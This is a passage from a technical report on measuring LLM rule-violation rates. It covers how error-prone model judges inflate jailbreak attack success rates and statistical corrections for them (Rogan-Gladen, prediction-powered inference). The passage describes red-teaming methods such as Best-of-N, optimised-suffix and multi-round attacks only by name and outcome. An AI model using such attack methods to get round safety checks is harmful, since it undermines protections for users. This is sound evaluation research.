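A judge with a specificity of 98% has a false positive rate $f$ of 2%. Over 50 attempts at each goal, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%, so the evaluator would report that attacks succeeded on nearly two thirds of the goals even if the model never broke a rule. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the chance is 39.5% when $f$ is 1%. For JADES, which has an $f$ of 5.8%, the chance would be 95%.

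Real judges probably accumulate errors more slowly than this, because their mistakes aren't independent. A judge that misreads one response to a prompt about tax planning may well misread the next 49, even if it never misreads a plain refusal. Suppose all the false positives come from a tenth of the goals, where the judge wrongly flags 20% of outputs. Its overall false-positive rate is still 2%, but after 50 attempts it will have wrongly counted about 10% of the goals as achieved, rather than the 64% that independent errors would produce. The evaluator has to check the judge on complete series of attempts to see how its errors cluster, because a test on single outputs doesn't show this.

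Repeated attempts raise the ASR even with a perfect judge, since a request with a 1% chance of producing a violation will probably produce one if it is sent enough times. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any attack. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% by all three methods. With 100, it was 100% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated the ASR at roughly 42%, by an informal standard. By that estimate, much of the increase seems to be genuine when Qwen3-30B is the judge, but well over half seems spurious when the judge only checks for refusal phrases.

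It is easy to compare attack success rates (ASRs) that were measured in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published claim that one attack, with an ASR of 89%, was more effective than another, with 31%. The first figure came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. In their own test, they repeated unaltered requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times at a high temperature and got an ASR of 83%. An earlier study of 17 attacks had reported 88% for the best of them against the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but anyone who reports a best-of-50 result should also report the ASR from sending each unaltered request 50 times.

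### Judges close to a coin flip

Attack research relies heavily on the outputs that a judge flags. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 such outputs. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, and tried them on four open-weight models with five methods, ranging from plain repeated requests to attacks that optimise a prompt automatically. People rated each output from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a 3 or above counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs, and paid labellers who had passed a short quiz labelled the rest. When the researchers checked 90 of the paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-not labels.

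A fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT had flagged every one of these outputs as harmful, but people agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper gives this share as 78%, but it also says that the most harmless scores were the most common.) In Mu's comparison, StrongREJECT's published scores imply that about 81% of its flags were correct. Mu used the written scoring instructions with a newer model instead of the fine-tuned version. The attacks also differed. One of the five methods, Best-of-N, made up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. If one in 10,000 compliant outputs were wrongly flagged, and these errors were independent, 10,000 such outputs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

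Schwinn and colleagues then gave four other judges 2,746 of the outputs. They selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of model and attack, so that a judge couldn't score well by always giving the same answer. The paper gives the average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

Labelling accuracy depended on both the model and the attack. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labelled 45% of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. Accuracy also differed between categories of harm, such as cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, and even more between individual requests.

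Adjusting how readily a judge flags an output wouldn't have solved the problem. For JailJudge, another of the four, Schwinn and colleagues calculated the probability that it would score a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge reached 0.64 for an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, but only 0.48 for a version of the same attack that uses a judge's feedback. One would expect this if the second attack tended to produce harmless text that judges score as harmful, although results from one judge and one model are weak evidence for it.

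The judges' mistakes also overlapped. When three judges were all wrong about an output, the fourth did far worse than usual. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on such outputs, and another's fell from 59% to 30%. A majority vote of the four would therefore have repeated many of their errors.

"Coin flip" fairly describes the judges' accuracy on these outputs, but not on everything a judge labels. Schwinn and colleagues asked people to label only what StrongREJECT had flagged, because most of the rest were obvious refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. The four judges were therefore tested only on outputs that a similar judge had already flagged, rightly or wrongly. If a judge correctly labelled 9,000 plain refusals and half of 1,000 difficult outputs, its accuracy on the whole set would be 95%.

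The selection also leaves out any harmful output that StrongREJECT missed. The 6,642 labels can show how often its flags were wrong, but not its sensitivity, so they aren't enough to calculate the true ASR. Missed outputs matter more for financial advice than for requests about bombs, because a general harm judge would probably pass a politely worded recommendation of an unsuitable annuity.

Schwinn and colleagues also multiply the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, which gives a lower rate. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from first place to last. The adjustment removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful outputs the judge missed, so it doesn't estimate the true rate. They also suggest collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, ten flagged outputs would give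 a 92% chance that at least one is actually harmful. That calculation assumes that precision is the same for every request. If the model never complies with a particular request, all ten flags will be false, and a person reading a few of the outputs would quickly notice.

### Keeping only what is easy to judge

Their other remedy is a smaller test, ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 of the 100 requests whose outputs the judges labelled most accurately. This raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%.

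Part of that improvement is probably luck. The balanced set has about 27 outputs per request, so some requests will by chance look easier to judge than they are. If all 100 were equally difficult and the true accuracy were 57%, choosing the best 41 would still raise measured accuracy by 4.5 to 9 percentage points, depending on how much the four judges' errors overlapped. But Schwinn and colleagues show that the chosen requests stay easier across different models and attacks, which suggests some of the difference is real. Measuring accuracy on a fresh set of labelled outputs would show how much.

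The idea is reasonable for research on attacks, because someone comparing two attacks wants the judge to add as little noise as possible, and the exact choice of harmful requests may not matter much. A regulated firm has less freedom to choose what to test. If a benchmark for the annuity rule kept only the easily judged duty to ask about income, it would no longer test whether the recommendation had a reasonable basis, which is the part of the rule most likely to lead to a complaint. The firm could use the easy questions to track weekly changes, but it would still need people to label a sample of the hard ones.

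Schwinn and colleagues also published the opposite kind of set, JudgeStressTest, with 971 outputs that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. It is useful for testing new judges, but because it consists of these judges' failures, a new judge's score on it is weak evidence of how that judge would perform on ordinary outputs.

### FinRisk-Bench's 97%

Very high success rates create a different problem, because they leave hardly any failed attacks to test the judge on. *Learning to Conceal Risk* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces FinRisk-Bench, a set of 522 harmful requests about tax evasion, insider trading and other financial misconduct. The paper reports average success rates of 93% to 95% across nine models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

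To check their judge, GPT-4.1, Cheng and colleagues sampled 200 conversations with GPT-4o. Three annotators with a background in finance labelled each conversation as a success or a failure without knowing which model or attack had produced it. The majority vote was "success" for 97% of the conversations. GPT-4.1 labelled 97.5% as successes and agreed with the majority on 97.5% of conversations. Cheng and colleagues conclude that model-based judgment is reliable under their rubric.

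The sample contained only six failures, so a judge that answered "success" every time would have been right on 97%. A judge's accuracy on this sample is therefore almost no evidence of whether it can recognise a failure. The published figures do show how GPT-4.1 did on those six. It counted 195 successes to the annotators' 194 and disagreed with them on five conversations. False positives must outnumber false negatives by one, and the two must total five, so GPT-4.1 labelled three of the six failures as successes (false positives) and two successes as failures (false negatives).

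The table repeats the calculation for the other two judges that Cheng and colleagues tested. The error counts, specificity and kappa are reconstructions, not figures from their paper.

| Judge | Accuracy | Published F1 | False positives | False negatives | Failures recognised | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98.0% | 98.96 | 2 | 2 | 4 of 6 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 98.70 | 3 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 0.53 |
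| Qwen3 235B | 97.0% | 98.44 | 4 | 2 | 2 of 6 | 0.39 |
| Always "success" | 97.0% | 98.48 (calculated) | 6 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

The reconstructed counts give F1 scores of 98.97, 98.71 and 98.46, slightly above the published ones. No other whole-number counts fit the reported success rates and accuracies, so rounding is the most likely explanation for the difference. Qwen3 235B's F1 is a little lower than the F1 from answering "success" every time.

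GPT-4.1's specificity on this sample was thus about 50%. With only six failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%, and its kappa of 0.53 is just as uncertain because nearly all the attacks had the same label. This hardly affects GPT-4o's measured attack success rate, because the annotators also judged nearly all of the attacks successful, and mislabelling a few failures can't change the total much.

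The error could be much larger for a model that resists attacks more often. Cheng and colleagues report an ASR of 78.5% against Claude Sonnet 4. If the judge's sensitivity were 99%, the true rate would be about 58% with a specificity of 50%, or about 79% with nearly perfect specificity.

Some evidence supports the better end of that range. GPT-4.1 also scored several older attacks, and by its labels three of them had a success rate of exactly 0% against Claude Sonnet 4. A judge that wrongly flagged half of all failures would have counted about 260 successes for each. GPT-4.1 must be very good at recognising outright refusals, and the six failures in the sample were presumably harder to label, perhaps because the answers engaged with the topic but stayed vague. GPT-4.1's specificity on Claude Sonnet 4 depends on which kind of failure was more common there. A few dozen labelled failures from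 Claude Sonnet 4 would settle this better than another 200 conversations with GPT-4o.

The judge's verdicts also guided the attack. Each conversation could run for up to five rounds of follow-up questions and stopped once the judge declared a success, so the longer a model went without a violation, the more chances the judge had to declare a false one. At a false-positive rate of 10% per round, five rounds would produce a false success 41% of the time if the errors were independent.

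Even if GPT-4.1 had matched the annotators perfectly, it would be unclear what the 97% measures. The rubric's criteria are that an answer is specific and shows risk in four respects, one of which is "Regulatory Violation Potential". It names no statute, jurisdiction or regulated firm, and an answer could meet it by helping a user break a rule without breaking one itself. The annotators used the same rubric, so their agreement with GPT-4.1 can't show that 97% of the conversations contained a violation that a regulator would recognise. In one conversation that Cheng and colleagues print as an example of a jailbreak, the user had bad intentions, but the model's final answer recommends synchronising system clocks and naming entities consistently across documents, which most auditors would welcome.

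### Adding severity and disagreement to the score

ASR counts a vague hint about laundering money and a complete plan for it as equal successes. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) proposes a score that also reflects how serious the output is. The paper tests this score on 989 harmful prompts about banking, insurance and other financial services.

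Three model judges label each output as a refusal, a safe alternative (such as general guidance on compliance) or a harmful disclosure. At least two must choose harmful disclosure for the output to count towards the ASR. Each judge also notes whether the output contains a legal or ethical disclaimer, and rates any harm as low, medium or high, with weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. With the settings that Dimino and colleagues chose, the score for one output is

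$$0.5\,p_{\text{safe}} \;-\; 0.5\,p_{\text{harm}}\,\bar{w}\,(1 - 0.2\,\bar{d}) \;-\; 0.1\,H$$

Here $p_{\text{safe}}$ and $p_{\text{harm}}$ are the shares of judges who chose those labels, $\bar{w}$ is the average severity weight among the judges who saw harm, and $\bar{d}$ is the share who found a disclaimer. $H$ is the entropy of the three labels, scaled so that it is 0 when the judges agree and 1 when each gives a different label. The Risk-Adjusted Harm Score (RAHS) is the average over all outputs, and higher is better. These are the scores for some outputs without disclaimers:

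| Labels from the three judges | Counts towards ASR | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three safe alternatives | No | +0.50 |
| Three refusals | No | 0 |
| Three harmful, all low severity | Yes | −0.17 |
| One harmful (high severity), two refusals | No | −0.22 |
| Two harmful (high severity), one refusal | Yes | −0.39 |
| Three harmful, all high severity | Yes | −0.50 |

The severity weights add information. After five rounds of attack, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 both had an attack success rate of 98.9%, but their combined scores were −0.341 and −0.304. A 2–1 split between judges adds a disagreement penalty of 0.058, so this penalty alone could explain the gap only if the judges split on about 64 percentage points more of Qwen3-8B's outputs. More severe disclosures or fewer disclaimers are more likely causes. A bank choosing between the two models would want to know which, but it can't tell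 from the combined score.

The disagreement penalty is harder to defend. Dimino and colleagues rightly argue that borderline outputs create uncertainty for a firm, but their formula treats disagreement in two conflicting ways. When one of three judges dissents from a high-severity verdict, the lower $p_{\text{harm}}$ improves the output's score from −0.50 to −0.33, but the entropy term then removes about a third of that improvement. The penalty also applies when two judges say "refusal" and one says "safe alternative", although none of them saw any harm.

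More importantly, the penalty depends on which judges are used. Replacing one judge with another that disagrees more often would lower a model's score even if its outputs stayed the same. This could change close rankings. Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B finished 0.003 apart after five rounds, and 2–1 splits on about 5% more of one model's outputs would produce a gap of that size. The penalty is also zero when all three judges make the same mistake, as they might if they all failed to apply an exception to a securities rule. Dimino and colleagues report no comparison between their judges and human experts, so it is unknown how often the judges agreed on a wrong label.

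The judges' prompt may also make the harmful label broader than intended. Dimino and colleagues define a harmful disclosure as operationally actionable instructions, but the prompt applies the label whenever a model "directly answers or provides operational details". General information without specific steps can count as low-severity harm. The score gives such cases a weight of 1/3, while the ASR counts them in full.

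Disclaimers pose a problem specific to regulated fields. A disclaimer reduces the harm term by up to 20%, on the reasoning that it may prevent some accidental misuse, but its legal effect varies much more widely. Instructions for laundering money are no less of a breach if they include a warning that it is illegal, whereas a required disclosure about a product may make an otherwise unlawful answer lawful.

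The attack success rate can't fall from one round to the next, because Dimino and colleagues kept earlier successes and continued only with prompts that hadn't yet produced a harmful disclosure. Nemotron-3-Nano's rate rose from 53% on the first attempt to 96% by the fifth round. If the judges' majority had wrongly flagged 5% of compliant outputs in each of the four extra rounds, with independent errors, the rate would have risen by about nine percentage points even if every attack in those rounds had failed. Most of the 43-point rise would still need another explanation, most obviously the attacker's persistence.

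A simpler way to use disagreement would be to publish, next to the ASR, the share of outputs on which the judges split, and to have compliance experts read those outputs. In the table above, the output that most needs a lawyer's review is the one that one judge considered seriously harmful and two considered a refusal. It counts as safe in the ASR, and as somewhat worse in RAHS than an output that all three judges called mildly harmful.

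## How to correct and report violation rates

When compliance experts label some of the outputs, an evaluator can use their verdicts to estimate the violation rate for all of them. One way is to turn around the formula for the reported ASR and solve it for the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It works for any violation rate, whether or not the outputs came from attacks.

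### A reported rate of 34%

Suppose a judge flags 34% of a chatbot's answers under the annuity rule. On a calibration set that experts have also labelled, the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.34 + 0.80 - 1}{0.85 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.14}{0.65} \approx 22\%$$

The evaluator knows the judge's error rates only approximately, and small changes in them matter.

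| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 15% |
| 85% | 80% | 22% |
| 85% | 85% | 27% |
| 80% | 80% | 23% |
| 90% | 80% | 20% |

A five-point error in specificity moves the corrected violation rate to 15% or 27%, while the same error in sensitivity moves it only to 20% or 23%. Most of the outputs are compliant, so a small change in the false-positive rate affects many of them.

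Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that takes this uncertainty into account. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{q_1+q_0-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here $p$ is the reported rate, $\theta$ the corrected rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The judge has labelled $n$ outputs, and the calibration set contains $m_1$ violations and $m_0$ compliant outputs.

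If the judge has labelled 10,000 answers and experts have labelled a random 200, of which 43 are violations, the 95% interval for the violation rate runs from about 13% to 30%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 expert labels, so having the judge label another 90,000 answers would hardly narrow the interval. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide, but the corrected rate there is zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. The annuity example would need about 600 expert labels to get an interval that narrow.

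The evaluator could also ignore the judge and estimate the rate from a random sample alone. Finding 43 violations in 200 answers gives the same estimate of 22%, with a narrower interval of 16% to 27%. Lee and colleagues derive when the correction does better than this simpler method. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% does better only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 5%, both would have to be about 96%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark.

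The correction is more useful when the calibration set isn't a random sample. An evaluator might include many violations to measure the judge's sensitivity precisely. The share of violations in that set doesn't estimate the chatbot's violation rate, but the judge's error rates on the set may still hold for the chatbot's outputs.

### Combining expert and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the expert labels to measure the error in the judge's overall rate, so it doesn't need the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose experts find violations in 22% of a random sample of 200 answers, and the judge flags 35% of the same sample. The judge's rate is 13 points too high on that sample, so the evaluator subtracts 13 points from the judge's 34% rate on the other answers and gets 21%.

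A tuned version, PPI++, applies only part of the adjustment:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{experts' rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the other answers} - \text{judge's rate on the sample})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The judge flagged slightly more answers in the sample than elsewhere, so the sample probably contains slightly too many violations. How much this should lower the estimate depends on how well the judge's labels track the experts'. The best value of $\lambda$ for this judge is about 0.5, which gives an estimated violation rate of 21.5%.

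*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods. The table applies the paper's formulas to the annuity example, with 10,000 answers that only the judge has labelled, and shows the approximate 95% margin of error in percentage points.

| Expert labels | Experts only | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.1 | ±11.9 | ±8.2 | ±6.7 |
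| 200 | ±5.7 | ±8.5 | ±5.9 | ±4.7 |
| 800 | ±2.8 | ±4.4 | ±3.0 | ±2.4 |

Tuned PPI is the best of the four methods, but the gain is modest. With 200 expert labels, adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts improves the estimate about as much as adding 90 more expert labels would.

The gain can disappear with real data. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbots' answers people preferred, with human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each set. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone should give an interval no more than about 26 points wide, so the models' predictions seem to have added no precision.

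Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge labels. The savings depend on the correlation between the judge's labels and the experts', which falls as violations become rarer. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would save slightly more than half of the expert labels at a true violation rate of 22%, but only a quarter at 5%.

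*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a much weaker correlation. Model judges explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings, so they could reduce the standard error by at most about 4%. Prediction-powered inference gave wider intervals than human labels alone at every sample size tested.

### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends the simpler adjustment that *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses, multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. In the annuity example, 54% of the judge's flags are correct, so this gives 0.34 × 0.54, or about 18%, instead of 22%. In general,

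$$\text{reported rate} \times \text{precision} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate}$$

The result is therefore close to the truth only if the judge misses few violations. In Gao's data, the adjustment lowers the HarmBench classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%, but it leaves the rate at about 8% for Qwen2.5-7B, which missed most of the harmful outputs. Gao says that the adjustment doesn't fix low sensitivity. Dividing the adjusted rate by the judge's sensitivity would, but to estimate sensitivity, experts would have to label outputs that the judge passed, which precision scaling avoids.

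Precision also depends on how common violations are in the calibration set. If half of that set were violations, the same judge would have a precision of 81%, and the adjusted rate would be 28%. PPI is also affected, and would give about 32% unless the evaluator reweighted the sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 22%, as long as the judge had the same false-positive and false-negative rates on both sets.

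### Weak judges and changing error rates

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the annuity example J is 0.65, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a 1.5-point error in the corrected rate. The judges' average accuracy of 53% or 57% in *A Coin Flip for Safety* implies a J of 0.06 or 0.14, so a one-point error would grow to between 7 and 17 points. Tuned PPI is less affected by a weak judge because $\lambda$ falls towards zero, which makes the estimate mostly the experts' own rate.

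A correction can also fail with a good judge if the judge's error rates differ between chatbots. Suppose two chatbots each break the rule in 10% of answers. The judge's sensitivity is 85% for both, but its specificity is 80% on the first and 90% on the second, so it reports violation rates of 26.5% and 17.5%. Correcting both with the first chatbot's error rates gives 10% for the first and −4% for the second, which the evaluator would round up to zero. The negative result at least shows that something is wrong, but a smaller difference in specificity would give a plausible but wrong number.

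*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such an error when judges marked two models' answers to exam questions with known solutions. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −13 points | −17 to −8 |
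| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33 points | −49 to −19 |
| Tuned PPI, separate calibration | +15 points | +6 to +24 |

Sharing error rates between the models made the comparison worse than no correction, and the interval excluded the true difference. Tuned PPI got the direction right but overstated the lead. In mathematics, the models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J wasn't statistically significant, but correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma nine points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Testing for a difference in J is therefore useful, but a nonsignificant result doesn't make it safe to share error rates between models or between attacks.

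Labelling a separate sample for every chatbot and attack is expensive, and small samples give unstable estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the violation rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within limits set from the expert labels. For example, if a judge has caught 17 of 20 violations, its estimated sensitivity must stay between about 72% and 91%. The limits add some bias but reduce random variation. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The limits can still be wrong, and they can't be used to detect whether the judge behaves differently on a chatbot whose outputs no expert has read.

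### A reported rate of zero

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated check for failures passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but an analyst who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can't account for these missed defects. When the reported rate is zero, the numerator is specificity minus 1, so the corrected rate is zero or negative. If an evaluator knew that the check caught 20% of defective conversations, zero flags in 100 conversations would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. But this check caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity may have been zero, in which case the absence of flags puts no limit on the true rate.

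The model judge in this system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms the order. The rubric had no category for such faults, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice". It also used "brand voice" for a scenario in which a customer mentions a dairy allergy after ordering and asks the agent to confirm anyway. None of this affected the result, because the automated check did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed test.

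An evaluator who measures a violation rate of zero should therefore find out what could have produced a flag, and have experts read some of the outputs that passed. Rechecking the outputs with a stronger judge may not be enough. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), people identified ten harmful responses that a safety judge had confidently missed. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine.

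### Giving a range when the rule is disputed

These corrections treat the experts' labels as true. Lee and colleagues assume that the experts agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. If a rule has two reasonable readings, the corrected rate is the rate under whichever reading resulted from that procedure.

Reporting the violation rate as a range shows how much it depends on this choice. In the earlier example, where the rate among 100 outputs is 20% or 35% depending on the reading, experts would split on the 15 outputs that account for the difference. An output that a single expert could reasonably label either way also counts as a split case.

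The evaluator can carry the range through to a corrected rate. Suppose these 100 outputs are the calibration set, and the judge labels them as follows:

| Experts' labels | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous violation | 17 | 3 |
| Split | 8 | 7 |
| Unanimous compliant | 8 | 57 |

If the split cases are compliant, the judge's sensitivity is 85% and its specificity is 80%, so a reported violation rate of 34% is corrected to 22%, as before. If they are violations, its sensitivity is 71% and its specificity is 88%, and the same 34% is corrected to 37%. How the split cases are classified therefore determines whether the judge's reported rate is much too high or slightly too low.

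Sampling error widens this range. With only 100 outputs, the 95% intervals around 20% and 35% together stretch from about 13% to 45%. With 1,000 outputs in the same proportions, they would stretch from 18% to 38%. More outputs can't remove the 15-point gap between the two readings.

Before an evaluator reports a range of violation rates, experts should check whether the annotators disagreed because of slips. Two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators separately read 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had overlooked a real defect, so the true rate is probably close to 20%. Reporting a range of 10% to 20% would make the rule look more disputed than it is.

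It also helps to record which question caused each split. If ten of the 15 cases depend on the exclusion for general educational information and the other five on whether the customer's finances were clear enough, a ruling on the exclusion would settle the ten together but leave the other five unsettled.

### Spending expert time

Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many labels. In the annuity example, going from 200 to 800 expert labels reduces the margin with tuned PPI from ±4.7 points to ±2.4. At ten minutes per answer, the 600 extra labels would take 100 hours of a lawyer's time, or 300 if three lawyers label each answer.

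Whether it is worth having lawyers label more answers depends on the decision. If a firm won't release a chatbot that breaks the rule in more than 5% of answers, an estimate of 22% with a margin of five points is enough to decide against release. If the estimate were 6%, more labels could change the decision. If the range came mostly from disagreement over one clause, the lawyers' time would be better spent deciding how to read that clause. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops tests that use an imperfect judge to determine whether a model's rate of unsafe responses is above a set limit.

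An evaluator can also reduce the number of labels needed by using the judge to choose which answers experts read. Suppose 5% of answers are violations and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so it flags 14% of answers. Experts could read 200 flagged answers and 200 that passed, and the evaluator could then weight each group's violation rate by its share of all answers. The margin of error would be about ±1.3 points, compared with ±2.1 for 400 answers chosen at random. A random sample would need about 1,100 labels to match that. Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't apply here, because it assumes that experts label a random sample. The ±1.3 is approximate, since experts would find only about one violation on average among the 200 answers that passed. They still have to read those answers, because otherwise the evaluator could only multiply the share flagged by the judge's precision,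 which leaves out the violations the judge missed.

Measuring sensitivity for a rare violation requires a larger labeled sample. A random sample of 200 answers with a violation rate of 5% contains about ten violations. If the judge catches nine of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If the ten violations are spread across several duties, there are too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity for each one. An evaluator can write extra violations to test the judge, but these may be easier to spot than the ones a chatbot produces.

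### What to put in the report

A reader needs enough detail to check the rate and to recalculate it if the interpretation of the rule changes. For the annuity test, this could look as follows:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Alabama's annuity rule, with its date, the full rubric and any facts labellers had to assume |
| Outputs | 10,000 answers, with the chatbot's version, the attack used and the number of attempts per request |
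| Labellers | Three insurance lawyers, who worked separately and didn't see the judge's verdicts |
| Agreement before discussion | Unanimous on 85 of 100 answers, with each lawyer's counts |
| Judge's errors | Flagged 17 of 20 unanimous violations and 8 of 65 unanimously compliant answers, with separate counts for each duty |
| Violation rate | 34% reported; 22% or 37% after correction, depending on the reading, with the method and a confidence interval for each |
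| Expert review | Which answers the lawyers read, how the evaluator chose them and which labels changed after discussion |

Reports should give the judge's errors as counts, since a sensitivity of 85% is a much less precise estimate when it comes from 20 violations than from 200. An overall agreement rate can't replace these counts. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with experts on 90% of outputs can still be wrong about the violation rate by ten percentage points in either direction. If all its errors were false positives, the measured rate would be 15% when the true rate was 5%.

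Evaluators can report the judge's settings in a Judge Card. For a comparison between chatbots, Fiedler also recommends reporting J for each one and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. If J is low or the difference is large, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and not picking the method with the most favourable result. The evaluator could still publish the experts' rate from a random sample, with its wider margin of error, and leave the judge's figure out of the headline.
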